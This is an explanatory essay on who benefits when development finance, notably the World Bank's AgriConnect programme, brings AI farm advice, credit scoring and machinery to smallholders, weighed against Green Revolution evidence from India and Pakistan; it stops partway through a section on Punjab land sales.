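# Who gains when AI-enabled farm technology arrives through development finance

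## What is being financed, and what counts as a gain

Development finance is money that public and philanthropic bodies lend, grant, invest or pledge as guarantees to promote development in poorer countries. It comes from the World Bank, regional development banks, richer countries' aid agencies and private foundations. For more than half a century, they have spent part of it on farming, including irrigation canals, fertiliser, rural roads and tractors. Some of it now pays for artificial intelligence (AI), such as phone services that identify crop diseases from photographs, software that assesses farmers' creditworthiness and, in fewer places, machines that steer or spray with little help from a driver.

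The intended beneficiaries are mostly smallholders, who farm small plots, often under two hectares, mainly with family labour. The World Bank's *FAQ* on agribusiness cites an International Labour Organization figure that 84 percent of the world's farms are smaller than two hectares. Smallholders live alongside hired labourers, owners of hundreds of hectares, and tenants, who work another person's land for a fixed rent or a share of the crop. A new technology can raise a district's harvest and still leave some of these people poorer.

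The World Bank Group launched AgriConnect, its main programme for small farmers, in October 2025. At the launch, the bank's president, Ajay Banga, set a target of $9 billion a year in agribusiness commitments by 2030 and said he aimed to draw another $5 billion from other sources, according to the World Bank's *AgriConnect* transcript. Commitments started at $4.5 billion a year, according to Devex's *Inside the World Bank's plan to boost jobs by investing in agribusiness*. The programme aims to reach 300 million farmers by 2030, and in October 2026 the bank reported reaching 27.7 million in the first year. Seventeen countries, from Angola to Uruguay, have launched national plans under it. The $9 billion is not an AI budget, because AgriConnect also includes roads, railways, irrigation, electricity, farmer training, crop insurance and subsidy reform.

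Cost may explain why AI is on the list. Devex's *The World Bank plants a $9 billion a year seed* reports that the bank approved a $300 million project in Togo, which it expects to reach more than 340,000 farmers. That is roughly $880 a farmer. Reaching 300 million farmers at the same price would cost about $265 billion, whereas five full years at $9 billion a year come to $45 billion. Partners will supply some of the difference, and a project in one small country is only a rough guide to costs elsewhere. Still, most of the 300 million will probably receive something far cheaper than the Togolese project offers, and advice by phone is among the cheapest kinds of farm support.

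### How the money reaches a farm

Development banks seldom lend directly to smallholders. The World Bank Group's two lending arms (IBRD, and IDA for the poorest countries) deal mainly with governments, according to Land Portal, an information service on land rights. Land Portal's *World Bank Group* profile describes how the International Finance Corporation (IFC) invests in private companies, from irrigation suppliers to warehouses. Another arm, MIGA, sells investors insurance against political risk. Together these bodies use five main instruments, which differ in who selects the recipient and who bears any losses.

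| Instrument | Who chooses the farmer or firm | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a government | The ministry that runs the project, on terms agreed with the lender | The treasury, and so taxpayers, who repay in any case |
| Credit line through a local bank | The local bank | Normally the local bank; a borrower who defaults can forfeit collateral |
| Equity in an agribusiness | The investor or fund manager | The shareholders, up to the sum they put in |
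| Guarantee | Usually the local bank | The guarantor for an agreed share, the bank for the rest; the borrower usually still owes the debt |
| Grant | The donor, or the government or farmers' group that spends it | The donor |

Real projects mix these. One in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, combined World Bank and commercial bank money to make 100,000 loans for farm and other businesses, targeting women-led micro-enterprises. Togo's banks put only about 1.2 percent of their lending into agriculture, and the country wants to raise that to 5 percent with credit guarantees and a new fund, according to Jagwani's *One year into AgriConnect*. Grants come from bodies such as the Global Agriculture and Food Security Program (GAFSP), which the G20 governments set up after the food crisis of 2007–08.

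Equity financing goes to technology companies, and farmers are those companies' customers rather than borrowers. At the World Bank's *Spring Meetings 2026* (2026), Francisco Jardim of the Brazilian investment firm SP Ventures described a fund with IFC backing that put about $45 million into 17 farm-technology companies between 2020 and 2024. The companies later raised another $300 million. The fund's return depends on what the companies are eventually worth, which may not rise with farmers' earnings.

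Letting a local bank decide who gets a loan matters because banks prefer borrowers with land titles and steady sales. Nidhi Pant, whose company S4S Technologies helps Indian women farmers process their crops, said at the AgriConnect launch that many of her clients have no collateral because the land is in the name of a husband or brother. They first borrowed at 31 percent from non-bank lenders. The State Bank of India later lent to them at 6 percent, which saves about $250 a year in interest on a $1,000 loan. According to Pant, the bank was willing to lend because the women had a secure market, as large food companies had agreed to buy their products.

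The right-hand column of the table records only financial losses. Suppose a government borrows from the World Bank to build an advice app, and the app recommends the wrong planting date. The treasury repays the loan, the software company keeps its fee, and the farmer who followed the advice loses a season's crop. None of the five instruments covers her loss unless someone has added crop insurance, which reaches barely 3 percent of small producers in Africa, according to EcoPortal's *El Grupo del Banco Mundial promueve el programa AgriConnect* (2026).

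### Advice, scoring and machines

AI farm technology falls into three groups. The most familiar is advice and forecasts. An AI advisory service uses AI to advise farmers on crops, weather, pests or prices by phone or app. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer who speaks to a chat app in Kikuyu, sends it a picture of her maize leaves and gets a diagnosis of fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae ruin crops across Africa. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes similar tools, which the bank calls "small AI", that work in local languages on basic smartphones. These tools provide information, but the farmer must still find the money for the pesticide.

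Scoring and mapping tools have different users, usually lenders, insurers or ministries. Banga said at the launch that data from phones carrying advice and payments becomes a credit history, and that lenders who can judge risk better charge less. Bizcommunity's *AI platform targets Africa's $65bn smallholder finance gap* describes one such system, which combines AI risk assessment with satellite data for credit and insurance. The insurer Pula uses satellite data to trigger automatic payments to farmers' phones when yields drop. The World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Agricultural Transformation* gives the example of Boomitra, a company that uses AI to measure soil carbon in Kenya so that farmers can sell carbon credits. Many of these services need a record of who farms which plot. Governments are building farmer registries, which link farmers to identities, plots and entitlements, partly to supply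 that record. The software may leave out tenants or wives whose names are missing from it.

Some of the technology is machinery, such as self-steering tractors, spraying drones, weeding robots and sensor-controlled pumps. These machines cost far more than a phone message, and in its FAQ the World Bank advises smallholders to share them or start with cheaper data services. Machines appear to be a minor part of AgriConnect so far. The bank's list of digital investments covers weather data, advice, finance and trading apps, and AI tools, but not robots. At the 2026 Spring Meetings session, someone listed fields that might help smallholders, including robotics, and asked for a favourite. Jardim chose financial technology and biological fertilisers and pesticides, but he is only one investor and has holdings in both.

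### Two kinds of investment

For the people who live by farm work, another division matters more. At the end of the 1950s the economist Amartya Sen separated farm capital that substitutes for land ("landesque") from farm capital that substitutes for labour ("labouresque"). Land-augmenting investment, such as irrigation, raises output per hectare and usually the demand for labour. Labour-saving investment, such as a tractor, does work that people did before. A simple identity connects the two:

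output per worker = output per hectare × hectares per worker

Irrigation changes the first term on the right, and a tractor mainly changes the second. Suppose a hectare of rice takes 100 days of work a year. A pump that allows a second crop might raise that to 180 days, while a machine that transplants the seedlings might cut the original 100 to 70. The two would have opposite effects on a family that lives on wages from farm work.

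Good advice on seed or fertiliser is land-augmenting, while a weeding robot is labour-saving. A sensor-driven pump can be both, since it may raise the yield and replace the person who used to open the gates. Credit scoring is neither, but it affects which farmers can afford the pump or the robot. Whether labour-saving investment is harmful depends a good deal on whose labour it saves, since a weeding robot frees up time for a household that weeds its own plot but deprives a hired weeder of wages.

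Lenders' own measures can blur the difference between producing more and employing fewer people. The IFC rates its investments partly by the percentage increase in farmers' labour productivity, one of the indicators in its *Agribusiness Sector Framework Brief* (2026). Productivity rises from 10 to 12.5 tonnes per worker if ten workers raise output from 100 tonnes to 125, but also if two of them lose their jobs and the other eight still produce 100. The IFC estimates jobs separately, through an employment multiplier for each million dollars invested, so a careful reader could tell the two cases apart, but only by using both figures.

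### Reached is not the same as better off

AgriConnect's main figure is the number of farmers reached. In April 2026 Anup Jagwani, who directs the World Bank Group's work on farming, put it at 7 million. In early September he and a co-author wrote of at least 10 million "with targeted investment", in a sentence that could refer to Africa alone. By mid-October the World Bank's *Farming and Agribusiness* overview gave a total of 27.7 million across more than 100 countries. These totals seem likely to cover different sets of projects, since six weeks of work in the field can hardly explain the last increase. EcoPortal attributes the 27.7 million to 300 active projects, and a hundred countries is several times the number with an AgriConnect plan.

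The overview does not define "reached". Another funder's indicator, the OPEC Fund's *Farmers reached*, counts farmers and companies that receive assets, inputs or services. Services include a loan, an insurance policy, membership of a savings group or a training course, so a farmer who took the course and changed nothing would count. One GAFSP indicator is stricter because it counts farmers who receive climate-related inputs or services separately from those who adopt them. Even adoption does not mean that a farmer's income has risen. EcoPortal's article says the 27.7 million reached have benefited, which the count does not show.

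Some funders promise more than reaching farmers. *IFAD Pledges to Transform the Lives of at Least 70 Million* (Chaumont, 2025) reports that the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United Nations agency and a partner in AgriConnect, pledged to raise the incomes, productive capacity and market access of at least 70 million small farmers by 2030. Such targets make funders easier to hold to account, as the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) shows. The Gates and Rockefeller foundations set it up in 2006 to double farm productivity and incomes and halve undernourishment in participating countries. Timothy Wise and Jomo Kwame Sundaram, two critics of the programme writing in allAfrica (2026), judge that it failed on these goals and note that it dropped them in 2022. Their verdict is hostile, but they could test the programme against a stated income target, which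 a count of farmers reached does not provide.

### Who can gain, and two ways to lose

An owner-farmer gains when the extra harvest is worth more than the cost of the tool and the loan. A sharecropping tenant splits the extra harvest with the landowner, who can also raise the rent, or take the land back if machines make it easy to farm without a tenant. Whether labourers gain depends on how many days' work they get and the daily wage. Women belong to all of these groups but are often in a weaker position, with no land title to offer a bank and, as the World Bank acknowledges in its FAQ, less access to devices and digital skills. The World Bank also concedes in the FAQ that there is "a real risk" of larger, better-connected farms benefiting first.

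Off the farm, suppliers of seed, fertiliser, machines and software gain customers, and lenders and investors share in the profit. Google and the seed and chemicals company Bayer are partners in AgriConnect. Suppliers can also lose. Aegro, a Brazilian software company in which SP Ventures has invested, gives small growers a free tool to compare what farmers within 100 kilometres pay for inputs, and Jardim reported price gaps of 30 to 40 percent for the same product. If growers use the tool, dealers who charge more will have to cut their prices. Food buyers, including labourers and the many smallholders who buy more food than they sell, gain when larger harvests make food cheaper. One household may own half a hectare, rent another half, send a son out for wages and buy grain before the harvest, so a single change can help it in one role and hurt it in another. The IFC's brief lists farmers,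 consumers and employees as the people its agribusiness projects mainly affect, and it has no indicator for tenants.

A farmer can lose in relative or absolute terms. If a new forecasting service raises a smallholder's income from $1,000 a year to $1,100 and a nearby large owner's from $50,000 to $65,000, the smallholder is richer but has suffered a relative loss, because the large owner now earns 59 times as much as she does, up from 50. Her neighbour, who has no phone and does not use the service, harvests the same amount of grain as last year. If the bigger crop in the district pushes the price down by 10 percent, the neighbour suffers an absolute loss, because grain that sold for $1,000 now sells for $900.

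People who argue over who gained from a farm programme are often thinking of different losses. These two losses can also occur together, as when a large owner uses the new profit to buy land that a tenant was renting. A single year's income can hide either one. A farmer who sells half her field to clear a debt has more cash than her neighbours that year, but only half as much land to plant the next. Banga said one of AgriConnect's purposes was to keep farmers from having to sell land because they lacked credit, insurance or a market.

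## Four answers to the question of who gains

People have long disagreed about whether new farm technology saves small farmers from having to sell their land or pushes them into selling. The debate took its modern form during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding wheat and rice, grown with fertiliser and irrigation, spread from the mid-1960s, above all in Asia. Breeders had developed the new seeds, known as modern varieties, because they feared that population was growing faster than food supplies. Harvests rose, and economists and political scientists soon disagreed about who had gained. Some said small farmers had benefited, while others said the gains had gone to large landowners and the firms that supplied them. A third camp holds that the poor gain mainly by giving up small farms, and a fourth holds that the answer depends on the technology and the rules around it. All four positions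 also apply to AI-enabled farm technology.

### Small farmers gain

A farmer can buy seed and fertiliser by the kilogram, so a modern variety works as well on one hectare as on a hundred. Economists call such technology scale-neutral, unlike a tractor, which a farmer has to buy whole. If the new seed is profitable on a large farm, it should be profitable on a small one too, provided the small farmer can get it.

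Osmani (1993), in *Growth and Entitlements*, makes this case at length for South Asia. He accepts that large farmers usually move first, since they can survive a failed experiment and banks prefer to lend to them, but he expects the lag to be temporary. Small farmers lose their fear of the seed as they watch a neighbour bring in good harvests year after year, and irrigation makes harvests less erratic. Credit reaches them too, sometimes through a large farmer who borrows cheaply from a bank and lends to his neighbours at a higher rate. Osmani thinks this is a useful service where banks turn small borrowers away, though critics called it exploitation. Once small farmers have the seed, they may use it more intensively than large ones, because it needs a lot of careful work and they have relatives to do it.

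The harder thing to explain is why large farmers, with their new profits, would not simply buy everyone else out. Osmani's answer turns on why poor people sell land. Most of them do it in distress, when they need a fixed sum for an emergency and cannot borrow it. In that case:

area sold = sum needed ÷ price per hectare

A family that needs $300 must sell 0.3 hectares of land at $1,000 a hectare, but only 0.2 hectares at $1,500. So if the new seeds push up the price of land, families in distress sell less of it. Families with better harvests also fall into distress less often. This argument holds only if the seller gets the higher price.

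Tenants cannot rely on it, because a landlord can take the land back without buying anything. Critics assumed that landlords would do so once farming became more profitable. Osmani points out that a landlord also profits from a tenant's bigger harvest. Eviction makes sense only if farming with hired labour has become more profitable relative to renting out, and seeds that need careful work tend to favour renting out. He allows that tractors could have the opposite effect.

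Finally, who gains depends on food prices. Osmani doubts that falling prices hurt many poor farmers without the new technology, because in South Asia such farmers nearly always buy more food than they sell. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, add that families who eat much of what they grow keep part of the benefit of cheaper production, while a large commercial farm that sells nearly everything bears the full fall in price.

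Osmani rejects the simpler theory of the Green Revolution's first enthusiasts, that more food would mean less hunger. He focuses on what Amartya Sen called entitlement, the food a household can obtain through its own harvest, wages or purchases. A district can produce plenty of grain that its labourers cannot afford. Osmani thinks the poor gained because the seeds gave them more to harvest and more paid work. Hazell and Ramasamy, in *The Green Revolution reconsidered*, start from the same worry, that growth may fail in its purpose if the poor are left behind, and their surveys in southern India became well-known evidence for the optimists.

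The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the fullest statement of this view for AI. Its argument starts from a shortage of advisers. In many countries, one government adviser serves thousands of farmers and gives them all much the same advice, suited to an average farm in an average season. Text-message services reached more farmers, but their advice was just as general. With generative AI, a farmer can describe her own plot by voice, in her own language, on a basic phone, and ask what to do next. Advice on when and how much to spray or fertilise can both raise her harvest and cut her costs. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than rich ones.

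If this is right, small farmers should take up AI advice faster than they took up seeds, because they have less to buy. People who had no adviser before should gain the most proportionally, and large farms should gain less because they could already hire an agronomist.

### Large owners and suppliers gain

In the early 1970s the economist Keith Griffin went to Morocco for the World Bank to check on an irrigation project it had financed. Land ownership in the area had been very unequal, and the bank's agreement with the government required a land reform to direct most of the benefit to the poorest farmers. As Griffin told Boyce (2011), in *Reflections*, the large farmers had learned of the plan in advance and bought out the smallholders at the price of unirrigated land. Ownership ended up more unequal than before. Griffin urged the bank to insist on the agreement, and the bank replied that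 it was too late.

The story counters Osmani's reasoning about land prices, because the sellers never received the higher price. The large farmers gained because they knew something their neighbours did not and had the cash to act on it. The technology itself did not favour large farms, since canal water is land-augmenting and should have helped both small plots and hired workers.

Griffin was one of several critics of the Green Revolution who reasoned this way. Ruttan (2002), who disagreed with them, sets out their argument as a sequence in *Controversy About Agricultural Technology*. Large farmers have better information and more money, so they adopt the new seeds first. Small farmers cannot afford the fertiliser that makes the seeds worthwhile. The large farmers then use their profits to buy their neighbours' land. Once their farms are big enough, machines become profitable, and the labourers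 lose their work too.

Marx and his followers had predicted something similar a century earlier, but they assumed that large farms were more efficient. The critics of the 1970s made their case without that assumption. Terence Byres, a Marxist economist, argued that seeds could be scale-neutral without being resource-neutral, because they could be planted on a plot of any size but only some farmers could pay for the whole package. Pearse (1980), in *Seeds of plenty, seeds of want*, called the result the "talents effect", after the parable in which a master gives more money to the servant who already has most.

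Government help could widen the gap between large and small farms. Chaudhry (1982), in *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes*, describes how critics made this argument in Pakistan. They said the new seeds went mostly to larger farms because the seeds needed irrigation and those farms had most of the tubewells. Fertiliser subsidies and guaranteed grain prices also favoured large farmers, who bought the most fertiliser and sold the most grain, and who had readier access to cheap official loans and government advisers. According to *Asian Drama Revisited*, India's strategy was to concentrate inputs on wealthier farmers, and rural violence followed in the districts with the largest gains. Frankel (1971), in *India's Green Revolution*, feared that widening disparities would eventually undermine political stability in the countryside.

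So far this chain mostly explains how the rich get further ahead. Critics suggested further ways the poor could end up worse off in absolute terms. Large farmers' pumps could lower the water table under a neighbour's shallow well, and landlords could evict their sharecroppers. Wolf Ladejinsky, a land-reform specialist who toured part of Bihar in 1969, wrote of the landlords that "their preference is to be rid of them". Osmani, who quotes him, complains that critics often treated evidence of growing inequality as evidence of growing poverty.

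Griffin would not have accepted the complaint, because he defines poverty differently. He told Boyce that a sensible measure is the number of people with less than half the median income. If every income in a village doubles, that number stays the same, even though everyone may eat better. On his definition, relative loss is poverty, and new seeds that raise all incomes in proportion do not reduce it. Harvest surveys cannot settle this part of the dispute, because it is about what poverty means. His definition also explains why his remedy is to redistribute land and other assets. He came to distrust progressive taxes and social spending because the rich avoid the taxes and capture the spending, and he says much the same of foreign aid.

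Current warnings about AI follow the same logic. In allAfrica's *AI Offers Promise for Agriculture, but Smallholder Farmers Risk Being Left Behind* (2026), the economists Abiodun Omotayo and Abeeb Omotoso compare AI on farms in richer and poorer countries and think it could raise yields almost anywhere. But many small farmers lack a steady internet connection, reliable electricity, digital skills or the credit to pay for equipment and subscriptions. Where that does not change, the economists expect AI to reinforce existing inequalities. GRAIN, an organisation that campaigns for small farmers, went further in *Digital control* (2021). It argued that farm platforms connect companies that sell pesticides and machinery with companies that control data, so the platforms' advice will tend to favour those products. It also expected small farmers to get worse advice, because companies collect little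 data on their fields.

Suppliers are in a stronger bargaining position than they were in the 1960s, when public institutes and foundations paid for much of the original seed breeding. A small number of companies in a few countries own the most advanced AI models and the chips and data centres behind them. *World Development Report 2026* treats this concentration as a source of dependence, but adds that poorer countries can adapt the models without paying to build their own.

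The critics therefore predict that large farms will adopt AI first and use the head start to acquire land, while software and input companies collect a growing share of whatever small farmers gain. The modern version of the Moroccan purchase would be an investor using satellite maps and price forecasts to buy a plot before its owner knows what it will be worth.

### The poor gain by leaving small farms

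Both of these camps want small farms to survive. In *African Agriculture in 50 Years* (2014), the Oxford economists Paul Collier and Stefan Dercon questioned whether they should, at least in their present numbers. Their argument starts from output per worker, which better seeds and advice raise by increasing yields. Giving each worker much more land would also raise it, but where land is limited, that requires fewer farmers.

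If 100 people in a village work 100 hectares and harvest two tonnes from each, output is two tonnes a worker. A very good advice service might raise that to two and a half. If 60 of them found work elsewhere and the other 40 could still farm all the land, output would be five tonnes a worker with no improvement in yields. The remaining farmers would probably need machines to do this, so by this argument a labour-saving investment can help the poor, provided the 60 can find other work.

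Collier and Dercon object to development policy that relies on smallholders alone, though they do not want giant farms everywhere. They think larger commercial farms are better at raising capital, adopting new methods and organising storage and sales. They also think many smallholders farm because they have no alternative and would rather have a wage. On this view, development money that makes a very small farm slightly more productive may delay a move to wage work that would have done the family more good.

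Writers from the other camps concede part of this. Osmani describes a family whose plot is too small to keep it busy. The family would like to start a business, but its land is worth too little to pay for one. When the new seeds raise land prices, the family can sell and leave farming. He counts that sale as a gain, although it looks the same as a distress sale in a land register. Hayami and Ruttan hold that rural incomes cannot rise quickly unless jobs outside farming grow as well.

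Hayami and Ruttan cite a study of a village in Punjab where wealthier families were sending members to white-collar jobs, while poorer families stayed and found work in the village. That suggests the first to leave are those who could already afford an education. Farmers who prosper may create some local jobs by spending more, but the economist Jacob Moscona notes that foreign demand drove industrial growth in South Korea and Taiwan far more than local demand did. In a country without such exports, people who leave farming may end up in casual work and slums, as Marx expected.

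Ruttan argues that small farms lose their advantage over large ones as wages rise, so rich countries tend to have large farms. Officials, he says, conclude from this that large farms make countries rich. He thinks that inference is irrelevant where the number of people who depend on farm work is still growing.

People who hold this view would expect AI advice apps to make little difference to poverty, and would look for larger gains from automation and better credit on farms that employ people. But *World Development Report 2026* warns that AI threatens call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software, finance and business services, which had offered people in developing countries a route into the middle class. If AI eliminates those jobs, its main effect on a farming family may be that a daughter who moved to the city cannot find work. Lenders who count the farmers they reach would miss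 that harm, as well as the gains of a family that sold its farm and prospered.

### It depends on the technology and the rules

Hayami and Ruttan think much of the argument about the Green Revolution confused the effects of the new seeds, which raised the demand for labour, with those of rapid rural population growth at the same time, which pushed wages down and rents up. The invented figures below show how the two can combine on one hectare. The owner of the land and equipment receives whatever does not go to labour.

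| Situation | Value of harvest, after inputs | Days of work | Daily wage | Paid to labour | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old seeds | $500 | 100 | $2.00 | $200 | 40% |
| New seeds, same number of workers | $800 | 150 | $2.60 | $390 | 49% |
| New seeds, many more workers | $900 | 200 | $1.60 | $320 | 36% |
| Labour-saving machine, same number of workers | $550 | 60 | $1.80 | $108 | 20% |

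With new seeds and the same number of workers, labourers do well. When the workforce also grows quickly, the owner's part rises from the original $300 to $580 while the daily wage falls. Hayami and Ruttan argue that wages would have fallen further without the seeds, although a visitor who saw richer landlords and poorer labourers might well blame the seeds. The machine, by contrast, reduces the work needed on each hectare, and labourers earn less both in dollars and as a share of the harvest.

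Seeds and machines do not always fall on opposite sides of Sen's distinction. Pumps are one exception, and Moscona describes another, a genetically engineered soy that was strongly labour-saving, whereas Green Revolution seeds complemented labour.

Hayami and Ruttan argue that prices determine which of the two kinds of technology a country gets. In much of Asia, land was becoming scarce and fertiliser was cheap, so it was profitable to breed varieties that turned fertiliser into grain. Where labour is scarce, it is profitable to build machines. If prices are left alone, research should tend to produce what suits local conditions, although small farms cannot fund it themselves. But governments and international lenders interfered with prices. Overvalued exchange rates made imported tractors cheap, subsidised loans made them cheaper, and in places rules on rents and tenancy discouraged landowners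 from letting land to small farmers. As a result, large farms bought machines that replaced workers, even in countries with many underemployed labourers.

Policy could also work in small farmers' favour. Osmani is optimistic about the seeds, but he thinks the critics' worst fears would probably have come true without subsidised water and fertiliser, wider lending and research on local varieties. Michael Lipton and Richard Longhurst were less hopeful in *New Seeds and Poor People* (1989), because they thought side effects of growth cancelled much of what each group of poor people had gained at first.

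This position is weakest on who makes the rules, although Morocco did have a good one in writing. *Explaining Agricultural and Agrarian Policies* (Binswanger and Deininger, 1997) treats farm policy as a product of politics, which the farm economy itself helps to shape. If large landowners have most of the influence, they are likely to get the subsidies that suit them, and "it depends on policy" becomes hard to tell apart from Griffin's view.

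Still, the fourth position gives the most specific predictions about AI. Advice that raises yields should help small farmers and labourers, more so where the workforce is growing slowly. Robots designed for countries with high farm wages should do harm where many people earn their living by weeding and picking, especially if a development bank offers cheap loans to buy them. Credit scoring could help or harm, depending on whether borrowers spend the money on pumps or on machines that replace workers, and on whether the scoring system covers tenants at all.

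### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, as Griffin's definition of poverty shows. At least five are about facts.

An early lag among small farms supports neither the optimists nor the critics, because both expect large farms to adopt first. The question is whether small farms catch up. According to Osmani, nearly all studies before the mid-1970s found such a lag, and nearly all later studies found that it had disappeared. Most AI tools are still new enough that an early lag could mislead people in either direction. Critics also argue that some small farmers may have lost their land before they could catch up, which adoption figures cannot rule out.

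Whether work disappears depends on how it is counted. A machine can cut the days worked per hectare each season while irrigation adds a second crop, so the total for the year rises. Hired work can also grow while family work shrinks, which benefits labourers and gives the family more free time. A study that reports only days per hectare per season could miss both changes.

The number of land sales alone tells us little about whether the sellers gained. Osmani's critics see a sale as a loss, while Collier and Dercon might see it as an escape. To find out which it was, researchers would have to find the sellers some years later and ask what they live on now. Evicted tenants are even harder to trace, because they sold nothing and may not appear in any register.

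AI may favour large farms in a way that seeds did not, because farmers buy seed by the kilogram, while a phone, a data plan or a subscription costs about the same for any size of farm. Suppose an advice service is worth $50 a hectare each year and costs each user $40. A farmer with half a hectare would gain $25 from the advice but lose $15 after paying for it, so she would be right to refuse it. A farmer with ten hectares would gain $460 after paying. If a donor pays the $40, the service becomes as scale-neutral as seed. Much of the optimists' case therefore depends on who pays for the service once a project ends.

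The last dispute is whether policy can change who gains while land ownership stays as it is. The harsher critics of the Green Revolution thought nothing would help the poor without land reform. Osmani replies that South Asia had almost no serious land reform and the poor gained anyway, because of cheap inputs and credit. He warns, though, that governments can withdraw both. The most useful evidence would come from places that received the same technology under different rules.

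## Whether small farms shared in the Green Revolution

Between 1967 and 1970 India's Planning Commission surveyed farmers three times about the new seeds. Lockwood, Mukherjee and Shand analysed the answers in 1971 and found that larger farms were more likely to plant the seeds. The pattern held in all three years and for all five crops in the surveys: wheat, rice, maize, sorghum and pearl millet. A year later Schluter and Mellor reviewed a wider set of local surveys and found the same pattern in most areas. Small farmers were not significantly ahead in any area. Prahladachar's *Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India* (1982) reviews these early results alongside later studies, so readers can see how long small farms lagged behind.

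### How the lag arose and closed

Small farmers could afford to lose less than large ones, but they do not seem to have been more timid. Osmani cites experiments in which farmers with different amounts of land were about equally willing to take risks.

The seeds also required more working capital, the cash a farmer spends months before earning anything from the harvest. According to the surveys Prahladachar reviewed, farmers in several northern Indian districts often had to borrow this money from moneylenders and big landlords at 18 to 40 percent interest.

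By the mid-1970s, small farms in most places had caught up with large ones in adopting modern varieties. India's National Council of Applied Economic Research surveyed 25,000 farmers in 17 states in 1975–76, and in 14 of those states it found no clear link between farm size and the area planted with modern rice. In two wheat districts, Ferozpur in Punjab and Muzaffarnagar in Uttar Pradesh, nearly every farmer had switched to modern varieties within five years.

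Osmani attributes this to lower risk and easier credit. In 1960–61 Punjab's village credit societies lent about as much per hectare as those in the rest of India; by 1977–78 they lent twice as much. Subsidies on fertiliser and water also reduced how much farmers had to borrow. Better varieties from plant breeders helped too. In North Arcot, a rice district in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, farmers were wary of the earliest varieties because these were prone to pests and diseases. They took up a better one in the late 1960s and later replaced it with others that suited local conditions.

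Small farms did not catch up everywhere. In one village in West Godavari, on India's south-east coast, canals watered the fields and farmers grew only rice, yet in 1972 farms of more than four hectares were still ahead. Water alone was evidently not enough there, but elsewhere the lack of it held back farms of every size. A study of 27 rice-growing blocks (subdivisions of a district) in the first half of the 1970s found modern varieties on more than half the rice land in only three. Prahladachar concluded that small farmers often caught up but that nobody should expect this to happen automatically.

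Adoption is also an imperfect guide to income. In Pakistan's 1972 farm census, which Chaudhry used, modern varieties covered 12 percent of small farms' rice land and 47 percent of large farms'. Small farmers may have lost nothing by adopting less, because they had planted nearly half their rice land with basmati, which yielded less but sold for about twice the price. A farmer who catches up, however, may still have lost something. A large farmer who switched in 1968 could have had five or six good seasons before his neighbour did the same. The neighbour would have fallen behind in relative terms, but he would have lost in absolute terms only if the large farmer's success hurt him, for example through the loss of his land or a lower price for his grain.

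### Eleven villages in North Arcot

The best-known evidence that small farmers gained comes from North Arcot, where the average farm in 1983 was 1.2 hectares. In 1973–74 researchers from Cambridge and Madras universities surveyed households in 11 villages chosen to represent the area. They found modern varieties on about 13 percent of the rice land, although official statistics gave 39 percent. Hazell and Ramasamy took a new team to the same villages in 1982–83 and followed 345 households for a year, but a drought had cut the district's rice harvest to roughly half its normal size. They repeated the survey in 1983–84 but had money for only five villages, and they picked those the drought had hit hardest.

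The table compares those five villages in the first and last surveys. A small farm here has one hectare or less, and annual incomes are in rupees at 1973–74 prices.

| | Small farms, 1973–74 | Small farms, 1983–84 | Large farms, 1973–74 | Large farms, 1983–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice yield (kg per hectare) | 1,773 | 2,777 | 2,524 | 2,176 |
| Land farmed (hectares) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.48 | 2.41 |
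| Income from the farm | 726 | 1,105 | 2,320 | 2,884 |
| Total family income | 1,199 | 2,286 | 2,764 | 3,268 |
| Families behind the income figures | 15 | 11 | 5 | 22 |

Small farms raised their yields by more than half and overtook the large farms, most of which had already adopted the seeds by the first survey. Family income rose by about 90 percent on small farms and 18 percent on large ones, so the income of a small-farm family rose from 43 percent of a large-farm family's to 70 percent.

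These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The 18 percent is based on five families in the first survey, so one family's unusual year could change it considerably. The weather exaggerated everyone's gains, because rainfall was 35 percent below average in 1973–74 and 15 percent above it in 1983–84. The first survey was also not a true baseline, since some farmers already had the new seeds and many others grew improved local varieties with some of the same advantages.

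Hazell and Ramasamy describe these problems themselves. To separate the effect of the Green Revolution from that of the weather, they modelled the regional economy with and without it under normal rainfall. In the model, the incomes of farmers and landless labourers rose by about 30 percent, and those of households outside farming by 20 percent. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but in both the model and the survey, small farms gained at least as large a percentage as large ones. Hazell and Ramasamy made only that more modest claim in a short policy statement, and it seems the right one to take from North Arcot. Any report that quotes the 90 percent figure should also give the sample size.

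Of the 1,087 rupees that small-farm families gained, about 380 came from their own farms and nearly 500 from wages. Harriss-White and Harriss, who both worked on the 1970s and 1980s surveys, doubt in *Green Revolution And After* (2007) that the seeds had much to do with the rise in wages. They put more weight on changes outside farming and on government programmes.

They also describe the first team's gloomy findings that farmers had gained about twice as much as labourers and that few small farmers could afford the pumps that made the seeds worthwhile. If the research had stopped in 1974, critics of the Green Revolution would now cite North Arcot as one of their best cases. But when John Harriss went back in 1976, he found that the seeds had spread much more widely.

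Harriss-White and Harriss accept the later findings, but they think small farmers remained insecure in a way that annual income does not show. Many borrow from merchants to plant. They have to sell at harvest, when prices are low, to repay the loan, and then they borrow again. A bad crop or a fall in prices can push such a family deeper into debt even if its average income has risen. Researchers kept studying the area until 2014, but according to *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* (2020), only one of the original eleven villages remained in the study by the fifth round.

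The table's row on land would worry Osmani's critics most, since small farms shrank and large ones grew. Hazell and Ramasamy attribute much of this to unlucky samples and warn against applying it to the whole region. A full listing of farms in the five villages shows a milder change, with farms of more than one hectare rising from 42 percent of the total in 1973 to 48 percent in 1982. The listing does not show whether anyone had to sell land.

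### Land sales in Punjab

Osmani's reason for expecting few forced sales was that a family in distress needs a fixed sum, and so sells less land when land is dear. For a whole village the argument has two parts:

area sold = families in distress × sum each one needs ÷ price per acre

Suppose ten families in a village each have to sell land to raise 1,000 rupees. At 500 rupees an acre they sell 20 acres in total, and at 1,000 rupees they sell only 10. If better harvests also mean that only six families need the money, they sell 6 acres. Large farmers may therefore end up buying less land than before, even if they are richer and keener to buy.

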